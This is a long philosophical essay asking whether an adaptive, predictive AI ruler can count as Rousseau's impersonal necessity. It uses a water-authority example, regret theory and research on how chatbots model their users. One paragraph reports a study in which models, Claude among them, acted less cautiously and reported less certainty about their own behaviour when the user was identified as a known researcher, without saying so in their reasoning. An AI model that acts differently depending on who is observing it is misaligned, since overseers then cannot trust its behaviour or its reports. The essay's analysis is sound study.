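# Whether a Predictive, Adaptive AI Ruler Can Count as Impersonal Necessity

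## Dependence on things, dependence on people, and what makes a constraint impersonal

An impersonal necessity is a constraint that is not aimed at the person it limits, does not take that person into account and does not yield to them. Gravity is the standard example, and drought is another. The eighteenth-century Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished such constraints from those that other people impose. He held that people remain free when they depend on things, but not when they depend on the will of others.

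Governments now hand some binding decisions to machines. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, list red-light cameras that issue traffic tickets, machine-learning systems that look for tax evasion, and algorithms that can decide about bail and parole. Here, an AI ruler is any AI system whose decisions bind people in matters they cannot easily avoid, whoever owns it. Such a system has no obvious will, which suggests that people might bear its rule as they bear the weather. Unlike the weather, however, an AI ruler can be responsive, meaning that its treatment of a person depends on what it predicts or observes of that person. Responsiveness covers prediction, personalization (different treatment for different people, based on data about each) and adaptation (changes to the rule of treatment itself, based on how people have behaved). The problem is whether these amount to something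 like a will.

### The passage in *Emile*

Rousseau's treatise on education, *Emile* (1762), follows an imaginary pupil and his tutor. Book II, on childhood after infancy, briefly distinguishes dependence on things from dependence on men. In Barbara Foxley's translation, dependence on things "does no injury to liberty and begets no vices" because it is "non-moral". Dependence on men is "out of order" (*désordonnée* in the French), gives rise to every kind of vice, and depraves master and slave together.

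For Rousseau, a free person wants only what he is able to do, and does it. A physical obstacle limits what he can do, but he can stay free by fitting his desires to that limit. Another person's will sets no such fixed limit, since that person may give in to tears one day and refuse the next. Someone who depends on him therefore learns to influence his will. The master also comes to depend on those he rules, because his power rests on their opinions.

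Rousseau illustrates the difference with boys playing in the snow, blue with cold and hardly able to move their fingers. They could go in and warm themselves, but they don't. If an adult forced them in, Rousseau writes, they would feel the constraint a hundred times more than the cold.

He allows that constraints made by humans can also create the harmless kind of dependence. If no human power could break the laws of nations, as none can break the laws of nature, dependence on men would become dependence on things. On this view, a human arrangement can count as dependence on things provided it binds as firmly as nature does and no individual can override it. An AI ruler might qualify on these terms.

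The tutor is harder to fit into this distinction. Rousseau wants the child to find necessity "in things, not in the caprices of man", yet the tutor arranges many of those things. Because the child does not know the limits of the possible, the tutor can widen or narrow them as he likes, and the child will feel only the force of circumstances. Emile's constraints therefore look impersonal but are not, because someone who studies him closely chose them for his benefit. Rousseau seems untroubled by this, presumably because Book II is about the vices a child picks up, and a child who detects no will behind his constraints has no one to flatter or defy.

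For adults, how a constraint appears cannot settle whether it is impersonal. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the modern republican account of freedom, which defines the opposite of freedom as domination, or subjection to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking out dominates the worker's speech even if he never uses the power. Someone who learns only years later that another person held such power over them was less than free at the time, whatever they felt. Pettit also draws a distinction close to Rousseau's. He prefers the old word "independency" to "independence" because "independence" suggests independence of all contingencies, while freedom requires only independence of another's will. If he is right, whether AI rule counts as necessity depends on how the constraint works, and the fact that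 a population experienced it like the weather would prove little.

### Five features of natural constraint

Rousseau never lists what makes dependence on things harmless. Five features suggest themselves, and only some of them stand in his text.

1. A natural constraint has no aim for the person. Rousseau has half of this. People bear patiently with the nature of things, he writes, and do not bear "the ill-will of another". But he also writes that nature does everything for the best, and that children seem to be small and weak on purpose, so that they can learn courage from minor injuries. He denies malice and whim to things. The stricter claim, that they have no aim at all, is a reconstruction.

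2. It holds no representation of the person. Frost settles on a field without any record or estimate of the farmer playing a part in it. This is reconstruction entirely, and Rousseau had little reason to raise the point, since no physical obstacle of his day kept track of anybody. The nearest he comes is his picture of spoilt children, one of whom beats a table while another whips the sea.

3. It applies the same regularities to everyone. Here the text is plain enough: necessity is a yoke under which "every finite being must bow". (Rousseau asks for a related generality in law.) The same regularities need not bring the same results. A flood ruins the house on low ground and spares the one on the hill, and water runs downhill in both cases.

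4. It does not change those regularities because of what someone does. Rousseau speaks of laws that no human power can break, so he clearly has in mind constraints that do not bend to force. That they also never tighten or loosen in the light of people's behaviour is an extension of his thought. Results do respond to behaviour, of course. A farmer who digs a ditch gets a drier field, but the ditch leaves hydraulics as it was.

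5. Pleading cannot move it. This is the most explicit of the five, and Rousseau's advice on crying infants rests on it too. The tutor's "No" should be "a wall of brass", which the child will try five or six times and then leave alone. A child never rebels against the answer "There is none left", Rousseau adds, unless he thinks it is a lie. The exception matters, because the cupboard is just as closed to him either way. What has changed is that he now suspects somebody of closing it.

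These features can occur separately. A tyrant who never listens to petitions has the fifth and perhaps none of the others, and his rule is still clearly personal. The fifth can even be a reason to object to a ruler. Sparrow (2026), in *Slaves to the algorithms?*, a talk on AI in government, argues that citizens will often be unable to contest decisions made with AI because the reasons for them are inscrutable, and that on a republican account this makes the decisions arbitrary. Rousseau similarly says in a footnote that a child will regard as caprice any will that he does not understand. So the fact that nobody can argue with AI rule is not enough to make it impersonal.

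### The case for necessity and the case against

The case for counting AI rule as necessity starts from the claim that a machine has no will. On the republican account, a dominator must be an agent capable of intentional interference. Sparks and Jayaram explain that this condition distinguishes domination from the effects of nature and chance, and they argue that automated systems have neither wills nor intentions. A police officer who applies a vague standard such as "reasonable suspicion" can act on a dislike, whereas an automated system has no other ends to serve and so cannot act in bad faith. Nobody's fate depends on its mood or on whether they showed it enough deference. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, describes the human biases this removes as those of "mood, hunger, pride, and the like". Because malice, pride and favouritism play no part in the decisions, people can learn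 the rules and plan their lives around them. Sparks and Jayaram concede that some automated systems fall outside this argument, since a loan algorithm that encodes a bank's interests transmits the bankers' will. They therefore ask for systems that the people's representatives put in place, that citizens can contest, and that give weight only to factors all can accept. In a footnote, they also set aside highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will" as remote from their present concerns.

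Someone arguing against impersonality can grant that the system has no malice or pride and point instead to what it does. It predicts how a particular person will behave, so it lacks the second feature. It also treats her individually, which puts the third in doubt, and if it revises its rule after seeing how she reacts, it lacks the fourth as well. Nor does agency obviously require passions. For Pettit, a system is an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal across varied circumstances, guided by its representations of them, and he counts town councils and teams of beach life-savers among the agents that can dominate. Hamilton comes closest to making the case from systems already in use. He argues that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media dominate their users, who change their behaviour even when nothing interferes with them. For example, a man shopping secretly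 for an engagement ring opens a private browser window so that targeted advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise, a precaution no one needs to take against a natural obstacle such as a river. But Hamilton objects to the companies as much as the algorithms, because the algorithms shape behaviour to benefit their creators and users have little means of holding either to account. His argument therefore leaves open whether responsiveness would be enough by itself.

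To some extent, the two sides have different machines in mind. Sparks and Jayaram's argument is strongest for a system whose criteria someone sets in advance and does not change from case to case. An advertising algorithm that tailors itself to each user's data fits that description poorly. A useful example would keep the purpose the same and vary only the responsiveness.

### A river and a water authority

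Suppose the households in a valley take their water from a river. In a dry summer the river runs low and everyone makes do with less. Households far downstream may get less than the rest, but only because of their location. Then a water authority dams the river and takes over the supply, and each household draws from a metered pipe with a daily limit. The authority could set that limit in three ways.

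Version A applies a fixed, published schedule. Every house gets 400 litres a day from October to May and 300 from June to September. A computer may open and close the valves, but a clerk with a calendar could do the same job.

Version B sets each household's limit with a fixed predictive model. A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. Here the inputs are a household's records (the number of residents, the size of the garden, past meter readings, the season) and the output is an estimate of how much water the household will use tomorrow. The function contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the process that sets them from examples. The authority's engineers feed in several years of meter readings. For each day on record the training program computes the model's estimate, measures how far it missed the true figure, and adjusts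 the parameters slightly so as to shrink the miss. It repeats this many thousands of times. If $x_i$ stands for one record, $y_i$ for the water the household really used and $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the estimate that the model gives with parameters $\theta$, then training searches for the $\theta$ that makes the total squared error

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2$$

as small as possible.

A system's objective is the quantity that its builders try to increase or that its training is set up to increase. The term doesn't imply that the machine wants anything. For the model in version B, the objective is accuracy, which rises as the error falls.

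Turning an estimate into a limit takes a policy, the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. In version B, the engineers write the last step by hand, allowing each household nine-tenths of its predicted use. A family of five with an estimate of 500 litres gets 450, and a widower with an estimate of 120 gets 108. The engineers then freeze the whole function from records to limits. The limits still change from month to month because new meter readings go into the estimates.

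The engineers gave version C an objective, the amount of water saved across the valley, and left its policy to training. The system sets limits, reads each household's meter, shifts the policy towards whatever went with larger savings, and repeats the process. Suppose that some households use less for the rest of the month after one sharp cut, while others fill every bath and bucket before a sharp cut takes effect, and save more under a mild limit. Over time, version C will give sharp cuts to the first group and mild limits to the second. This can happen without anyone at the authority deciding on it, and quite possibly without anyone there knowing.

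Officials own the dam in all three versions, and the households may depend on those officials' will whatever the software does. To see what responsiveness adds, we can assume that the officials are the same in each version and always want to get the valley through the summer. The river and the three versions then compare roughly as follows.

| | River | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
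| Aim for the person | None | None for any one household; officials want the valley to use less | Accurate estimates, then a cut of a tenth | Whatever change in each household's use saves more water overall |
| Representation of the person | None | None | An estimate of the household's use | A record of its use and of how it reacts to limits |
| Same regularities for everyone | Yes | Yes | One function, different limits | One policy at any given moment, different limits |
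| Regularities change because of what people do | No | Only if officials publish a new schedule | No, though limits follow the meter readings | Yes, continually |
| Pleading has an effect | No | No | No | Not in words, but a reaction that shows on the meter can shift the policy |

The bottom right-hand entry has no counterpart in Rousseau. His tutor either gives in to entreaties, and so teaches the child to make them, or refuses to yield at all. Under version C, writing to the authority every day would not change a household's water limit, but filling the bath would.

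## Indifferent, reactive and strategic environments

Many things besides water authorities react to what people do, and most of them have no will. Overworked soil yields less the following year, and a wolf turns when the person it is chasing turns. We need to know what kind of responsiveness something shows before we can count it as evidence of a will. The cases range roughly from things that don't respond to people at all to opponents that plan against them.

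### Clocks, torpedoes and cats

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an early attempt at such a scale. It classified behaviour by an object's observable inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal construction. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that used tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

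The classification divides behaviour into passive and active. Passive behaviour draws all its energy from outside, like the flight of a thrown stone, while in active behaviour the object supplies its own. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final state in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this condition. A clock does not, even though somebody made it for a purpose, because its movement leads to no final state.

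Most purposeful behaviour of interest here uses feedback, in which the object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. A homing torpedo corrects its course all the way to its target, whereas a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any correction. Feedback can also be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows the source it is reacting to.

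None of this requires a mind. Rosenblueth and his co-authors add that purpose in their sense is compatible with determinism, so a piece of software that "only computes a function" may still have a purpose. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think the concept of purpose is unavoidable, because a person who reaches for a glass of water selects a goal and the muscle movements follow.

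Their scheme does not cover politics, though. The cat foresees the path of the mouse, but the scheme treats the mouse only as a moving body. Higher orders of prediction add more moving bodies, as when someone throwing a stone at a running animal has to foresee two paths, but they add no further layers of expectation. The classification has no place for a mouse that doubles back because it expects the cat to cut the corner, or for a cat that allows for this. People under a ruler are much more like that mouse than like a moving light, since they form expectations about the ruler and act on them.

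### Wiener's two devils

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, supplied the missing distinction. He pictured the scientist as playing against a devil of disorder, which could be either Augustinian or Manichaean. The names come from rival views of evil, which Augustine saw as a mere lack of good and the Manichaeans saw as a power in its own right. The Augustinian devil's policy can be extremely hard to work out, but the devil will not change it just to confuse someone who has done so. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so it bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and adopts another at the first sign that someone is beginning to see through it.

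Indifferent and strategic environments call for different tactics. A physicist can repeat an experiment as often as she likes without nature changing the result in response, so her success depends on her best moments. In chess, an alert opponent punishes a single slip, so a player's worst moments decide how well he does. Wiener admitted that he could do effective science even though carelessness kept ruining his chess. He also rejected the idea that scientists should play safe by guarding against a malicious nature, because they would spend their effort countering tricks that nobody is playing.

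Facing Wiener's second devil differs from facing a drought because the devil changes its behaviour in response to being understood. The devil is also malicious, but the difference does not depend on malice. A tax office that keeps its audit criteria secret and replaces them once accountants have worked them out puts taxpayers in the same position, even if nobody there wishes them any harm.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster makes a similar distinction, without the theology, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Someone is parametrically rational if they treat their surroundings as given, however uncertain, and choose the best response. They are strategically rational if they recognise that their surroundings include other people whose choices depend on what those people expect them to do. A farmer deciding when to sow needs only parametric rationality. Game theory deals with strategic rationality,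 and in the chapter *Strategic Interaction* Elster suggests that "the theory of interdependent decisions" would be a better name for the field.

Putting these distinctions together gives the following scale.

| Environment | What its behaviour depends on | Example | What a person facing it has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing the person does | Drought | How likely each outcome is |
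| Reactive, without a goal | What the person has done | Overworked soil | The after-effects of their own actions |
| Goal-seeking | How far it still is from its goal | A target-seeking torpedo | What the goal is |
| Predictive | Where the person seems to be heading | A cat after a mouse | What the forecast relies on |
| Strategic | What it expects the person to do, including in reply | A chess player | What the opponent expects of them |

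Real systems can skip steps on this scale. The water authority's frozen model, for instance, forecasts each household's use but never checks whether its limits saved any water.

In 1948 the Dominican friar Père Dubarle imagined a government that would be a strategic environment for its subjects. Reviewing Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, he described a *machine à gouverner* that would collect data on production, the market and the like, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and work out the most probable course of events. Wiener quotes the review at length. Unlike the weather, Dubarle's machine would act within society. It would make the state the best-informed player in every game, able to offer the other players a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation. Dubarle also saw that forecasting would be difficult because the rules of human games shift as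 the players react to each result. He thought the forecasts could be stable only if most players were ignorant or were willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few.

Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, and that the real danger was people using it to control others. He was judging the machines of his day. Computers have since learned to bluff at poker, his own example of a Manichaean game.

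### Games against nature

The formal version of the scale starts with a game against nature, which has only one player. A person picks an act $a$, a state of the world $s$ occurs, and she receives a payoff $u(a,s)$. Nature receives no payoff, so it has no stake in which state occurs. In the standard set-up, her choice does not affect the probability of any state.

Suppose a household is choosing a crop. Beans yield 10 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, while millet yields 5 and 4. If one summer in four is dry, beans yield $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 2 = 8$ on average and millet yields $0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 4 = 4.75$. A cautious household that looks only at the worst case plants millet. It gives up an average of 3.25 a year by guarding against the weather as if it were an adversary, which is the waste Wiener objected to.

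If a hostile landlord controls the irrigation and sees the seedlings before he decides whether to open the sluice, beans will always pay 2 and millet will always pay 4, so the cautious household was right. The payoffs are the same as before, but whether the summer is dry now depends on what the household plants.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Most dealings with a ruler are repeated, and online learning theory covers repeated choice. In each round an algorithm picks an action, receives a payoff and adjusts. Whatever determines the payoffs is called the adversary, even if it is not hostile. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) distinguishes two main types. The payoff in a round depends only on the action in that round if the adversary is oblivious, but can depend on everything the algorithm has done so far if the adversary is adaptive.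 *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives weather prediction as an example of the oblivious type and competition with other stock market traders as an example of the adaptive type.

"Adaptive" has a weaker meaning in the 2012 set-up than it has for a ruler that rewrites its own rule. The adversary prepares all its payoff functions before play begins, and it counts as adaptive because those functions take the player's history as an input. A table of penalties that an office publishes in January and never changes would also count.

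Regret measures how much better the player could have done. The usual comparison is with the best single action, repeated in every round. If $x_t$ is the action in round $t$ and $u_t$ the payoff, ordinary regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

The first sum swaps in the alternative action $a$ but leaves the history as it was. Against an oblivious adversary this does no harm, because the history makes no difference to the payoffs. Against an adaptive one, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out, it describes a peculiar situation in which the adversary reacts to one course of action while the player secretly follows another. Their remedy is policy regret, which changes the history too:

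$$P = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

Suppose a household deals with a water authority for ten weeks. Each week, the household gains 2 if it saves water and 3 if it overuses water. But after any week of overuse, the authority deducts 2 from the household's gain the following week.

| What the household does | Week 1 | Each of weeks 2 to 10 | Total |
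|---|---|---|---|
| Over-uses every week | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 12 |
| Saves every week | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Saves every week, while the authority reacts as if it had over-used | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |

Ordinary regret uses the bottom row and compares the over-user's 12 with the better of 12 and 2, so it is 0. Policy regret uses the middle row and is $20 - 12 = 8$. A household that always saves has a policy regret of 0 but an ordinary regret of 10, because over-using every week would have brought in 30 instead of 20 if the authority had gone on treating it as a saver.

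The over-using household can check its reasoning every week and find no mistake, because last week's penalty is already in place and over-using beats saving by 1 with or without a penalty. In a drought that nobody can influence, that reasoning would be enough. Under a ruler that reacts, the household also needs to know how it would have fared if it had behaved differently all along, and its bills never show that. Each act also affects how the household is treated later, so it does well only if it takes the ruler's reaction into account. Rousseau had a fairly similar worry about people who depend on a master, although here there is no one to flatter.

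### How much a person can learn about a ruler that reacts

People living under a reactive ruler can't, in general, make their lives easier by working out its reactions through trial and error. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that for any method of learning there is some adaptive adversary against which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In their construction, the losses depend only on the player's first action. If the player opens with one particular action, which it had some chance of choosing, every later round brings the maximum loss. Otherwise, no round brings any loss. A player that opens with the bad action still has zero ordinary regret throughout, because nothing it does after the first round changes its losses.

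Under a permanent record, a household could lose its allowance for good because of what it did in its first week. It could then try every kind of behaviour without learning why it lost the allowance.

The player can do better if the ruler, as the adversary, reacts only to the last $m$ rounds. The player can then hold one action for a block of more than $m$ rounds, record the average payoff, and try another action in the next block. In the standard problem with a fixed set of actions, this method keeps policy regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

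The water authority remembers only one week, but the household needs blocks much longer than that to learn that saving is better. If it alternates week by week, over-using brings 3 and saving brings 0, so over-use looks far better. In blocks of four weeks, each brings a total of 6. Saving does better only in longer blocks. In blocks of ten weeks, over-using brings 12 and saving brings 18, even though each saving block starts with a penalty for the earlier over-use. If the authority remembered for a year, the household would have to experiment for many years, which few households could do.

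"Policy Regret in Repeated Games" (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) suggests that a ruler with aims of its own that reacts gently may be easier to live with than a disinterested one that reacts sharply. The paper constructs a reactive adversary that gives a payoff of ½ to a player who repeats the action of the last two rounds, 1 to a player who breaks such a run, and 0 to a player whose last two actions differed. Against this adversary, any player who keeps either ordinary regret or policy regret low must have a great deal of the other. The paper also considers an opponent who pursues its own payoff and uses a "stable" learning algorithm, meaning roughly that altering a few of the player's recent moves would barely change what the opponent does next. If both sides use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, each has low policy regret as well.

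The gap between the two measures can arise without a ruler. Suppose the household has its own well, and over-pumping lowers the water for a week, so that drawing any water during that week adds 2 to the household's losses. Every number in the ten-week example stays the same, including the policy regret of 8. The well and the authority would differ only if the household found a way round the penalty, perhaps by running a hose from a neighbour's supply. The groundwater would still respond to pumping as before, but an authority that wanted the valley to save water would probably change the rule.

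### The crying infant

Rousseau has a much simpler way of telling things from wills. In Book I of *Emile*, an infant reaches for something far away. If he reaches silently, he has misjudged the distance, and Rousseau would have an adult carry him slowly to the object. If he cries as he reaches, he knows how far away it is and is ordering it to come or someone to fetch it. In that case the adult should pretend not to hear. The child has to learn not to command people, because he is not their master, and not to command things, because they cannot hear him.

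The infant's crying brings the nurse but never the moon, so he learns that his surroundings contain two sorts of object and that only one sort responds to crying.

Testing for a will by seeing whether something responds to crying can miss a will or detect one that isn't there. A tutor whose "No" never gives way has a will, but crying does not reveal it. If a cot with a microphone and a motor rocked whenever the baby cried, the baby would think it had a will. The result also depends on what the tester tries, since a water authority that ignores letters may still react to meter readings.

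Rousseau thought that infants react to intent as well as to whether they get a response. He recalls seeing a nurse slap a crying baby, who fell silent and then choked with rage. Rousseau was sure that a hot coal falling on the child's hand by accident would have upset him less than that light slap, because the slap was so clearly meant to hurt. He took this as proof that people have an innate sense of injustice. One baby's reaction is weak evidence for that, but the passage does show that Rousseau distinguished responding to a child from intending to hurt him.

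### Predators and germs

Wolves and drug-resistant bacteria both respond to people, and we call both natural. This seems to count against the view that a constraint becomes a will when it responds to people.

The difficulty with wolves comes mostly from the word "natural", which means that nobody manufactured the wolf but leaves open whether it has a will. It seems reasonable to say that it has a limited one. A hunting wolf has a target, tracks it and heads it off, and it appears to meet Pettit's conditions for an agent. Elster treats the capacity for strategic behaviour as specifically human, which would put the wolf one row above the bottom of the scale. Even if he is right, calling wolves a natural hazard does not show that they are indifferent in the way hail is.

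Bacteria are a harder case. A drug that a hospital relies on stops working, and later its replacement fails too. Wiener observed that a germ may mutate just when people think they have beaten it, with traits that look as if it had developed them on purpose to send everyone back to the start. He regarded this as a limit on the claim that nature plays fair.

The mechanism involves no deliberation, however. Mutations occur at random with respect to what the organism needs. Elster compares them to misprints. Breaking a typesetter's glasses will produce more misprints, but it will not produce the particular ones that correct a book's factual errors. Most bacteria exposed to the drug die, but a few mutants survive and their descendants take over, without any bacterium having to represent the doctor or the drug policy.

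Elster calls an environment made up of evolving organisms "quasi-strategic", because selection cannot wait (pass up a favourable mutation now to take a better one later) or use indirect strategies. Both limits could matter in practice. If resistance to one drug happened to leave a strain more vulnerable to another, doctors could give the first drug to make the second more effective. Selection would still favour resistance to the first drug, whereas a human enemy who understood the plan would forgo that immediate advantage.

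A population of bacteria can change how it affects people in response to what people have done to it, without any will. Something can therefore respond to people, and even change its pattern of response, without having a will.

### Hume's gaoler

An example from the Scottish philosopher David Hume points the other way. In section VIII of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he describes a prisoner with "neither money nor interest" (influence) who is considering how to escape. The prisoner finds the gaoler as immovable as the walls and would rather work on the stone and iron. On his way to the scaffold, he foresees his death as surely from the loyalty of his guards as from the action of the axe. Hume wants to show that human actions follow from motives as regularly as physical effects follow from their causes, and that we reason from one to the other without noticing a transition.

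To the prisoner in Hume's example, the gaoler is as fixed an obstacle as the wall, though Hume never denies that the gaoler has a will. Someone might object that the gaoler is more responsive than he looks, because the prisoner is poor. A rich prisoner could try to bribe him, which would be impossible with a wall. If the prisoner started a tunnel, the gaoler would presumably move him to another cell.

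If an incorruptible gaoler locks a prisoner's cell, throws away the key and never looks in again, nothing the prisoner does or might do will affect his treatment. But he is still in the cell because somebody decided to put him there and leave him, and he depends on that person's will as fully as anyone could. A constraint can therefore express someone's will without responding to the person constrained.

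It would still be hard to say that something has a will if no consideration could ever have moved it. Before he threw away the key, the gaoler could have changed his mind if he had come to doubt the verdict or if the governor had countermanded the order. But the considerations that move a will may have nothing to do with the person it confines, which is why an official can rule people's lives without taking any notice of them.

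The more telling signs of a will appear when people try to get round a responsive system. If the system gives up an immediate gain for a later one, or drops a policy because somebody has seen through it, it does something that selection cannot do and the well never does. Formal tests of agency are attempts to define such signs precisely.

Lacking these signs would not be enough to make a system impersonal. Resistant bacteria have no will, but the constraint they place on a hospital, unlike gravity, changes in response to what the hospital does. Bacteria don't fit neatly on either side of Rousseau's contrast between things and people, and an AI ruler might not either.

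## How an AI ruler predicts the individual

A predictive AI ruler has a model of the people it affects, unlike frost or resistant bacteria. How much this matters depends on what the model contains and how the ruler uses it.

### From records to a forecast

A very simple version of the water authority's frozen model might estimate a household's use tomorrow by adding 40 litres for each resident, half of last week's daily average, and 10 litres for each degree above 20°C in the weather forecast. For a family of five that averaged 520 litres a day last week, the estimate is 200 + 260 + 40 = 500 litres if the forecast is 24°C.

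The numbers that go into the sum are the model's features. Engineers chose the features, and training determined the weights (40, a half and 10). Only two features describe the family, so another family with the same two numbers would get the same estimate, even if one takes in laundry and the other has a leaking pipe.

Nobody chooses the features of a large language model, a network that learns to predict the next word in a text. The model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each of its layers computes a new list from the previous one. The final layer gives probabilities for the next word. Training determines what the numbers in between represent, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. If a benefits office used such a model to decide claims, the claimant's letter would be the data, and the information about her in the activations would replace the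 features chosen by engineers.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such information in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot. They had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social class in 13,900 conversations. After each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or the gender, and so on) and recorded the activations $x$ at that point. For each category they then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability:

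$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\sigma$ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Depending on the attribute, the best probes correctly classified 94 to 98% of the conversations the researchers held back from training. But the categories were broad and the users imaginary, so this is much easier than classifying a real person.

A probe can find information in a chatbot's activations that plays no part in its answer. The researchers therefore shifted the activations towards one category or its opposite and had another language model, GPT-4, judge which answer went with which category. With the most effective method, GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93 to 100% of the questions. When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the unaltered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social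 class to low, it stated that there were no direct flights.

The probes that read an attribute best were not the ones that changed the answers best, so finding a representation does not always reveal what drives the treatment. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports the same difference for truthfulness and sentiment. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces inferences about gender to individual neurons and finds that they appear at no fixed position in the text. An inspector therefore could not simply look up how a system represented a claimant.

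The dashboard group later found similar pictures of the user in several other open chatbots, with evidence that these pictures help determine the answers (*What Kind of User Are You?*, 2025). In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) scripted 14,000 conversations with three models to test the effect of stereotypes. When users gave no demographic information, the models inferred it from cues such as foods and hobbies. For some groups, the inference persisted even when it contradicted what the user had said. For example, a user who had introduced himself as a man could be represented as a woman after talking about clothing design. Pushing the activations towards the stated identity countered this.

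Researchers can also measure the effect on treatment. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote matched conversations that differed only in cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a piece of slang, and asked five models for film recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users shifted them in none. Among clear shifts, larger ones tended to accompany larger changes in the model's activations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Removing the change in activations could suppress the shift, often more effectively than an instruction to ignore demographics, but how selectively this worked varied widely by model and attribute.

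Results from scripted cues may not hold in ordinary use. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on examples of users announcing an attribute. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar announcements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what the models inferred from natural conversations.

Their own method uses natural conversations and two copies of the same model. One copy reads the conversation. The other receives only a question about the user and 128 numbers computed from the first copy's activations. Training adjusts how those numbers are extracted and inserted until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when it has the whole conversation. The numbers can then be used to read the model's picture of the user and to edit it. In a Llama model, editing them changed 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute,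 compared with 21% for the usual way of altering activations and 13% for a random change. It also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes.

Holmov and his co-authors call this picture a belief and stress that it may be false. They estimate that about a fifth of it is specific to the individual user, while the rest describes a default user who is male, European and on a middle income.

Some AI systems recognise particular people. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gave versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, 280 user identities through details such as an email address. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just predicted fell by 5 percentage points, and it was less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Most models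 from other companies also reported lower confidence with her. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned who the user was. For well-known AI researchers, the average shifts were only a point or two. The models knew these people from their public work, but a government's system would not need its subjects to be famous, because it could have a file on each of them.

### Accuracy about groups and about one person

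Predictions about a person can be poor even when they draw on detailed data about her. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running study of children and their families to predict six outcomes for children, parents and households. Despite the rich data and modern machine learning, the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark's. The error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so a better algorithm would probably not have helped much.

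Researchers now also build "digital twins", language models that receive one person's past answers and answer new questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of over 2,000 people, using each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were 71.7% accurate. Participants didn't always match their own earlier answers either, and the twins' accuracy was about 88% of theirs. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that a twin always leaves out some information about the person, since no set of inputs captures a whole person.

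That 88% doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from knowing the individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) checked this by inviting the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and giving the model different amounts of information about them.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
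| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all the person's past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. The answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers have twins who do too. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might give 3 for both, and the full twins 3 and 5. Every guess is one point off, but only the full twins get the order right.

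The researchers tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was still only 0.232. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that models answering personality questionnaires can achieve low average error by staying close to what is typical of the population, though GPT-4 is a partial exception. These results concern surveys, however, and a ruler may have better data for its purpose. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that training on people's observed behaviour can improve predictions of their later actions. Years of meter readings might well predict a household's water use better than answers to 500 questions about its opinions.

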